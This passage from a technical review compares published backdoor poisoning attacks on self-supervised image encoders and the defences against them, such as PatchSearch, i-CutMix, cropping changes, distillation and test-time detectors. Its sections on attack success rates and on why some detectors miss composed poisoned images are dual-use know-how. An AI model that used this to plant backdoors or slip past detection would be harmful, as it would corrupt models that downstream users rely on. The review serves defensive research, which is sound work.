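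Feature normalization may also explain some of the difference. Chen and colleagues scale every feature vector to length 1 before training the classifier, so the classifier receives only the vector's direction. This could help the attack if the vectors of patched images point towards the target category but are unusually short or long. Tejankar and colleagues also scale the vectors to length 1, and then standardize each entry, yet their average was 14.2%. Normalization alone therefore does not produce a result near 50%, and nobody has compared the same encoders with and without it.

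The remaining difference is in pretraining. Chen and colleagues extended it from 200 to 300 epochs because contrastive methods converge slowly, and say that they otherwise matched the settings of the original attack. But their MoCo v2 batches contained 512 images instead of 256. Their encoder therefore trained on each poisoned image 50% more times but had about a quarter fewer weight updates, roughly 74,000 instead of 99,000. Either change could affect the attack, and no published experiment separates their effects.

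A well-trained encoder, an easy target and a classifier with many labels could also combine to produce a result that none of them would produce alone. More than one team has reached an ASR of about 50%. Wang and colleagues reached 50.4% with MoCo v2 by pasting a patch on nearly 700 similar images, almost all from one category, although their method tends to find categories that are easy to attack.

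BYOL results follow the same order, rising from 29.1% in the original to 42.0% in the re-run and 70.2% in Chen and colleagues' experiments. The highest figure is less surprising for BYOL, because gas mask, one of the original ten targets, had already reached 74.4%.

### CorruptEncoder in other hands

The results for CorruptEncoder differ in the other direction, with lower attack success in the re-run. Zhang and colleagues report 96.2% with MoCo v2 on ImageNet100-A, and 97.8% for the stronger CorruptEncoder+ on ImageNet100-B. Chen and colleagues measured 55.1% for CorruptEncoder+ with MoCo v2 on ImageNet-100. Clean accuracy was similar, at 69.6% for the original attack on ImageNet100-A and 68.0% in the re-run, so the gap in attack success is not simply due to worse encoders.

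The target category seems a weaker explanation here than for SSL-Backdoor. In the original experiments, the attack success rate on ImageNet100-B was at least 84.3% for every target and reached 99.4% for the Komondor, a dog breed. The patch is also unlikely to be the problem, because the re-run used a larger one.

The reference images are a more plausible cause. The attack depends on the final classifier recognizing them, and Zhang and colleagues took theirs from the test set of the classifier's own dataset. Chen and colleagues used the published ones, which show a few animals that a classifier for a different set of categories might misclassify. Testing this would require only the classifier's predictions for the reference images, which neither paper reports.

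### Success that fades during training

Training length could also have lowered the re-run's result. In the CorruptEncoder runs that Chen and colleagues tracked, the ASR often reached 60% to 80% within the first 50 to 100 epochs and then declined. They saw a similar pattern for CTRL on CIFAR-10. They report the ASR at the end of training rather than at the best checkpoint, so their results include any late decline.

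The decline can explain only part of the gap. Even a success rate of 60% to 80% was well below the original paper's 96.2%, so choosing the best checkpoint would not have reproduced that result.

It also cannot explain the high figure for SSL-Backdoor, because 100 extra epochs should have lowered that attack's ASR if it fades too. The BYOL checkpoints of Tejankar and colleagues suggest that the timing depends on the target. With Rottweiler as the target, false positives peaked at 3,145 at epoch 60 and ended at 1,927. With ambulance, they were only 285 at epoch 60, peaked at 1,042 at epoch 100, and ended at 896. Rottweiler therefore had eleven times as many false positives as ambulance at epoch 60, but only about twice as many by the end.

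Checkpoints from one long run are also an imperfect guide to shorter runs, because MoCo v2 lowers its learning rate along a cosine curve that reaches zero in the final epoch. At epoch 200, the learning rate in a 300-epoch run is still a quarter of its starting value, while in a 200-epoch run it has reached zero. To isolate the effect of training length, researchers would have to complete separate runs of different lengths and repeat each several times.

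### Which attack comes out ahead

These differences affect the ranking of the attacks as well as their individual scores. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, CorruptEncoder beat SSL-Backdoor by 96.2% to 5.5%. In those of Chen and colleagues, the improved version led with only two of four training methods:

| Attack | MoCo v2 | BYOL | SimSiam | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | 50.9% | 70.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
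| CorruptEncoder+ | 55.1% | 20.4% | 26.1% | 42.1% |

Each paper compared a new attack with older ones, and in each the new attack had the highest ASR with MoCo v2 on the ImageNet tasks. This does not imply that the comparisons were unfair. A team knows its own attack well and will notice when something is wrong with it, but may accept a weak result from someone else's attack without looking for a mistake.

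A high ASR can also be misleading when a clean encoder scores highly too. On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues measured an ASR of 99.1% against MoCo v2 for BLTO, which uses an optimized trigger. But the trigger looks so much like the target category that clean encoders also assigned 80% to 90% of triggered images to that category. After they corrected for this, the ASR was 13.1%. This is a minor problem for small patches on ImageNet-100, where clean encoders assign fewer than 1% of patched images to the target category.

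The 2026 re-run by Dai and colleagues, who proposed none of these attacks, only partly resolves the disagreement. They found SSL-Backdoor near chance on ImageNet-100 with all four methods they tried, which contradicts the 50.9%, but their encoders were also much less accurate. Like Chen and colleagues, they found Noisy Alignment far stronger than SSL-Backdoor with MoCo v2, and both teams measured an ASR of about 85% for Noisy Alignment. That result is the best replicated of the high success rates on ImageNet-100.

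## Defences that remove poisoned images or break the link

A developer who has the pretraining images can try to find the poisoned ones, delete them and train again, or change the training so that the encoder doesn't learn to link the trigger patch to the target category. Someone who has only downloaded the finished encoder has to retrain it on other images or check each image before classifying it. Several of these methods work very well against SSL-Backdoor, but the most thoroughly tested one does much worse against composed images.

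### PatchSearch

Tejankar and colleagues designed PatchSearch for a developer who has no labels and no trusted images, and who doesn't know the patch or the target category. It exploits the fact that a trigger patch covers little of the image but has a large effect on the encoder's output. The method has six steps:

1. Pretrain an encoder on the poisoned set and use K-means to divide the feature vectors into 1,000 clusters.
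2. For a given image, find the 60-by-60-pixel square that did most to put the image in its cluster. Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image behind a classifier's decision, locates the square, with clusters taking the place of categories.
3. Paste the square on 1,000 other images and count how many of them move to the cluster it came from. This count is the poison score. The 1,000 images come from near the centers of their clusters, so they are hard to move.
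4. Score two random images from every cluster, discard the quarter of the clusters with the lowest scores, and repeat until no clusters are left.
5. Paste the squares from the 20 highest-scoring images on random training images, and train a small network to tell the results from unaltered images. Delete every training image that this detector flags.
6. Pretrain the final encoder on the remaining images.

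Because poisoned images tend to share clusters, step 4 quickly concentrates the search on a few suspicious clusters. The search scores only about 8,000 images (6% of ImageNet-100). It took 1.5 hours with a ViT-B encoder, compared with 16 hours for pretraining, so most of the added time comes from pretraining twice. The developer can shorten the first run, since the search only needs an encoder on which the attack already works.

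In experiments with BYOL and MoCo-v3, the detector found 98% to 99% of the poisoned images, and about half of the images it deleted were poisoned. With BYOL, it deleted about 1,115 images, of which roughly 480 were clean, a negligible loss from a set of 127,000. The 2% of poisoned images it missed amount to about 13, far fewer than the 65 at which SSL-Backdoor had already stopped working on MoCo v2.

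The table shows SSL-Backdoor's average attack success rate (ASR) over ten target categories. It includes results with i-CutMix, a change to the training images that the same team tested.

| Encoder and poisoning rate | No defence | PatchSearch | i-CutMix | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v3, ViT-B, 0.5% | 34.5% | 0.8% | 4.9% | 0.4% |
| MoCo-v3, ViT-B, 1% | 51.2% | 1.5% | 8.8% | 0.8% |
| BYOL, ResNet-18, 0.5% | 42.0% | 0.7% | 7.4% | 0.5% |
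| MoCo v2, ResNet-18, 0.5% | 14.2% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 0.6% |

PatchSearch alone brought the ASR close to that of a clean encoder and lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.6 points. It also restored patched accuracy. For MoCo-v3 at the 0.5% poisoning rate, patched accuracy rose from 46.9% to 64.5%, compared with 64.6% for a clean encoder.

Tejankar and colleagues got their MoCo v2 result by running the search with a MoCo-v3 encoder, then pretraining MoCo v2 on the images that remained. When they ran the search with a MoCo v2 encoder, only about half of the 20 top-ranked images were poisoned, apparently because the attack was too weak on that encoder to stand out. A developer who wants a small MoCo v2 encoder may therefore have to train a larger, more vulnerable one first.

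PatchSearch also worked against stronger versions of the attack. With five patches on each poisoned image, false positives fell from 1,997 to 42, and with a single 100-pixel patch they fell from 2,482 to 35. The developer must choose the size of the square in step 2 without knowing the size of the patch. Tejankar and colleagues suggest trying several sizes and keeping the one whose poison scores vary most relative to their average, which picked the best size in their tests. On a set with no poisoned images, PatchSearch deleted about 6,000 clean ones and lowered accuracy slightly. The method assumes that the trigger is a small patch.

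### Composed images and the search

Zhang and colleagues ran PatchSearch on SSL-Backdoor and on their own attack, CorruptEncoder. It found 83.7% of the poisoned images from SSL-Backdoor but only 37.1% of those from CorruptEncoder. They attribute the difference to the varied backgrounds around CorruptEncoder's patch, which give the poisoned images more varied features. Step 4 may discard many of these images early if they don't fall into a few clusters.

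Zhang and colleagues do not report the ASR after the search, but it probably stayed high. About 410 of the 650 poisoned images would have remained, and CorruptEncoder+ had reached 88.4% on Pets with only 260 images that carried the patch.

For Noisy Alignment, Chen and colleagues did pretrain again after the search:

| | MoCo v2 | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|
| Images deleted | 38,710 | 28,666 |
| Share of poisoned images found | 46.3% | 49.1% |
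| Share of deleted images that were poisoned | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| ASR afterwards | 61.0% | 77.1% |

With MoCo v2, the detector found nearly half of the poisoned images, but it deleted about 30% of the whole training set to do so. Deleting the same number of images at random would have caught about 30% of the poisoned ones. Because the deletions also removed many clean images, the poisoning rate fell only from 0.5% to about 0.4%, which helps explain why the attack still worked.

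The attack was strong on both encoders, so this failure has a different cause from the one Tejankar and colleagues encountered with MoCo v2. The most influential square in a composed image may often come from the reference picture instead of the patch. The detector would then learn to flag ordinary pieces of photographs, which would explain why it deleted so many clean images. Checking the 20 top-ranked squares would settle this.

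PoisonCAM, a later method, covers part of an image instead of pasting that part onto other images. If covering a region changes the image's cluster, that region may be the trigger. *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking* (Qian, Xue and colleagues, 2023) reports 96% accuracy in detecting the trigger on poisoned ImageNet-100, compared with 3% for the best earlier method. If the earlier method is PatchSearch, the 3% is hard to reconcile with the results of Tejankar and colleagues, unless the comparison used an encoder on which PatchSearch performs badly.

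### Pasting crops of other images

i-CutMix doesn't look for poisoned images at all. During pretraining, the program pastes a random crop of another training image onto a view, and the loss then treats the view as a partial match for both images, in proportion to the area each one covers. It lowered the ASR of SSL-Backdoor by more than four fifths in every setting. It also raised clean accuracy, by about 5 points with MoCo v2 and MoCo-v3 and by half a point with BYOL.

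Tejankar and colleagues ran an ablation study of the method, using MoCo-v3 with Rottweiler as the target category. In the last three rows of the table, the loss matches each view only with its original image.

| Pasted onto the view | Clean accuracy | False positives | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.5% | 1,412 | 28.5% |
| Crop of another image, weighted loss (i-CutMix) | 75.6% | 268 | 5.4% |
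| Crop of another image | 71.4% | 104 | 2.1% |
| Black box | 71.5% | 1,333 | 26.9% |
| Box of random noise | 70.5% | 1,480 | 29.9% |

The weighted loss accounts for most of the gain in accuracy, but the pasted crops provide the protection against the attack. Black boxes hide the patch or the dog just as often as crops do without protecting as well, so hiding them can't explain the effect. Tejankar and colleagues believe that pasting in part of a real image makes small regions an unreliable guide to the rest of the picture, which pushes the encoder to use the whole view.

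On clean encoders, the scoring step of PatchSearch measures how strongly ordinary squares, such as a piece of a dog's face, pull other images into their cluster. Training with i-CutMix lowered the sum of each category's highest score by 71% for BYOL and 45% for MoCo-v3. Encoders trained without i-CutMix thus rely heavily on small regions even when nobody has attacked them, and a trigger patch exploits this reliance.

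The pasted crops may also work more directly, by spreading the patch to other categories so that it no longer appears only with Rottweilers. At a 0.5% poisoning rate, one crop in 200 comes from a poisoned image. If every training image receives a crop, then in each pass through ImageNet-100 about 630 images, nearly all from other categories, receive a piece of a poisoned one, and some of those pieces include the patch. Taking the crops from a separate clean collection would show how much this spreading of the patch contributes.

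Neither Zhang's team nor Noisy Alignment tested i-CutMix against its own attack. i-CutMix might be less effective against these attacks, because many views of a composed image contain little besides the patch, so the encoder has no larger scene to use instead.

### Changing the crops

Zhang and colleagues tested their explanation of CorruptEncoder by restricting how images are cropped. This restriction is also a defence, which they call localized cropping. It takes the second view from a slightly enlarged version of the first view's region. The table gives the results for different enlargements.

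| Cropping | Clean accuracy | ASR of CorruptEncoder |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61.2% | 89.9% |
| Localized, enlarged by 0.5 | 61.0% | 84.1% |
| Localized, enlarged by 0.3 | 58.5% | 17.1% |
| Localized, enlarged by 0.2 | 56.3% | 0.9% |
| Localized, enlarged by 0.1 | 55.7% | 0.8% |
| No random cropping | 31.1% | 2.0% |

At a setting of 0.2, the defence stops the attack but lowers accuracy by about 5 points. It also stops CorruptEncoder+, reducing its ASR from 97.8% to 0.8%. No setting in the table gives both full accuracy and a low ASR, because the distant crops that make the attack possible also help the encoder learn which parts of an object belong together.

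Removing random cropping also stops the attack (even a clean encoder has an ASR of 2.2% without cropping), but it halves accuracy. Chen and colleagues found the same with Noisy Alignment, where removing random cropping lowered the ASR from 82.3% to 0.9% and clean accuracy from 66.1% to 36.1%. Requiring each crop to cover at least 80% of the image lowered clean accuracy nearly as much.

Using ContrastiveCrop alone, which finds the main content of an image and crops around it, still left CorruptEncoder with an attack success rate of 90.8%. According to Zhang and colleagues, the selected region contains both the object and the patch, so the two can still end up in separate views.

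Localized cropping could strengthen SSL-Backdoor. That attack worked only when both views of an image could show the patch, and two neighboring crops are more likely to both show it than two independent crops. Zhang and colleagues tested localized cropping only against their own attacks, and a developer doesn't know which attack to expect.

### Training a new encoder from the old one

Distillation trains a new encoder, the student, to imitate the backdoored one, the teacher, using only clean images. Saha and colleagues used a version called CompRess. For each image, CompRess compares the teacher's vector with its vectors for a random set of other images and converts the similarities into a list of probabilities, which the student learns to reproduce. Since none of the images carries the patch, the student is not trained to copy the teacher's response to it.

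| Attack on MoCo v2 | Clean images, as a share of the pretraining set | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor, 1% poisoning rate | no distillation | 50.1% | 34.0% |
| | 25% | 44.6% | 0.8% |
| | 10% | 38.3% | 0.9% |
| | 5% | 32.1% | 1.1% |
| CorruptEncoder, 0.5% poisoning rate | no distillation | 61.2% | 89.9% |
| | 20% | 58.7% | 1.0% |
| | 5% | 49.4% | 1.1% |

The CorruptEncoder figures come from Zhang and colleagues. Chen and colleagues also brought Noisy Alignment below 1% in this way, again with a large loss of accuracy. No other defence here has such consistent results against all three attacks.

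Finding the clean images is difficult. Even 5% of ImageNet-100 is more than 6,000 images that someone has to confirm are clean, and using so few lowers accuracy by 12 to 18 points. PatchSearch needs no trusted images, and in the same SSL-Backdoor setting it kept clean accuracy at 49.4% with an attack success rate of 1.0%.

Full fine-tuning, which trains the whole network instead of freezing the encoder, suits a user who has labeled images for one task. With MoCo-v3 and 1% of the ImageNet-100 labels, Tejankar and colleagues found that it lowered the ASR from 34.5% to 13.9% and raised clean accuracy from 70.6% to 72.2%. The fine-tuned network still produced 686 false positives on patched images, compared with 18 on unpatched ones. A very high learning rate would erase more of the backdoor, but also more of what the encoder had learned. Full fine-tuning also requires the user to store a separate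 network for every task.

A developer could instead pretrain with a masked autoencoder, on which SSL-Backdoor barely works, but this is a worse choice when labels are scarce. Tejankar and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored masked autoencoder and a MoCo-v3 encoder protected with PatchSearch and i-CutMix. With 1% of the labels, the autoencoder reached a clean accuracy of 65.7% with 98 false positives, and MoCo-v3 reached 78.2% with 17. With 10% of the labels, the accuracies were almost equal.

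### Checking pictures at test time

Someone who downloads an encoder may have neither its training images nor the means to replace it. *DeDe* (Hou, Li and Yao, 2024; presented at CVPR 2025) addresses this case by checking each input picture. It trains a decoder to rebuild a picture from its feature vector and a few visible fragments. If the encoder has given a patched picture of a cat the vector of an airplane, the decoder's output doesn't look like the input. DeDe flags the picture when the reconstruction error exceeds 1.5 times the average error in training.

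DeDe trains its decoder with 90% of each image hidden. At test time it hides 99%, so that the decoder's output depends mostly on the feature vector. The training images need no labels, can come from another dataset, and may include a few poisoned ones.

DeDe detected 93.1% of images carrying BadEncoder's patch but also flagged 6.9% of clean images. This false-alarm rate is a problem if attacks are rare. If one image in 1,000 carries the patch, only about one in 75 flagged images is actually patched.

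Hou and colleagues did not test SSL-Backdoor or CorruptEncoder, but Chen and colleagues tested DeDe on SSL-Backdoor and Noisy Alignment. They also tested DECREE, an older detector that searches for a small pattern that gives many clean images similar vectors when added to them. The table gives the AUC, which is the chance that a detector rates a random patched image as more suspicious than a random clean one, and is 0.5 for guessing.

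| Detector and dataset | BadEncoder | SSL-Backdoor | Noisy Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeDe, CIFAR-10 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| DeDe, ImageNet-100 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| DECREE, CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| DECREE, ImageNet-100 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.31 |

On ImageNet-100, both detectors were close to useless. The SSL-Backdoor figure slightly understates DeDe's ability, because that attack redirected only about half of the patched pictures, and a detector can't be expected to flag a picture whose vector has hardly changed. But DeDe scored only 0.67 against BadEncoder, which succeeded on 97% of pictures. Larger images can't fully explain the poor results, since Hou and colleagues perfectly detected a patch backdoor in a CLIP model at 224 by 224 pixels.

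Two methods from 2026, both with the same first author as Noisy Alignment, replace DeDe's small decoder with large public models. *DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a public image generator to turn the suspicious encoder's vectors into images, then compares each image with the original in the feature space of a trusted encoder such as DINOv2. Comparing meaning instead of pixels avoids false alarms over details missing from the vector. The paper reports much better detection than earlier methods, both for poisoning attacks and for attacks that tamper with the encoder.

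*The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares vectors directly instead of examining the image. It trains a small network on clean images to check whether the suspicious encoder's vector for an image fits the vectors that several trusted encoders give the same image. The defence flags vectors that fit poorly, and a second version of the network can correct them. The paper covers more than ten attacks, including some that use patch triggers.

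Its theoretical guarantee concerns an ideal version of the mismatch score $E$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{mixed}}[E]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}[E]\;\ge\; I(Z^{s};Z^{r})$$

- $\mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}$ is the average when all the vectors come from the same image.
- $\mathbb{E}_{\text{mixed}}$ is the average when the suspicious encoder's vector comes from a different, random image.
- $I(Z^{s};Z^{r})$ is the mutual information between the suspicious encoder's vectors $Z^{s}$ and the trusted encoders' vectors $Z^{r}$.

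However, a patched picture is not quite a random mix. A panda with a Rottweiler's vector should stand out, but a Doberman with that vector may match the trusted encoders' output fairly well. DEFUSE should have the same weakness.

Both methods also assume that the public encoders are clean, although developers train those on web images too. A user who trusts DINOv2 could often build the classifier on it instead of the suspicious encoder. The methods make most sense when the suspicious encoder is clearly better for the task, as it might be for microscope images, but the public encoders may also be less reliable on such images.

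### Requirements and costs

| Defence | What the defender needs | Assumes a small patch | Effect on clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchSearch | The pretraining images and two pretraining runs | Yes | Loses less than 1 point |
| i-CutMix | Control of pretraining | No, but tested here only on patches | Gains 0.5 to 5 points |
| Localized cropping | Control of pretraining | No | Loses about 5 points |
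| Distillation | Clean unlabeled images and a new training run | No | Loses 2.5 to 18 points |
| Full fine-tuning | Labeled images and a separate network for each task | No | Gained 1.6 points in one test |
| DeDe | Unlabeled images and a check on every picture | No | None, apart from false alarms |
| DEFUSE and the Platonic defence | Trusted public models and a check on every picture | No | Depends on false alarms and corrections |

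A developer who controls pretraining has little reason to leave out i-CutMix, and can also add PatchSearch, which requires a second run. The defences with good results against composed images on ImageNet-100 are distillation and tighter cropping, and both reduce accuracy. Combining i-CutMix with milder localized cropping, such as the 0.3 setting, might recover some of that accuracy, but none of these teams has tried it.
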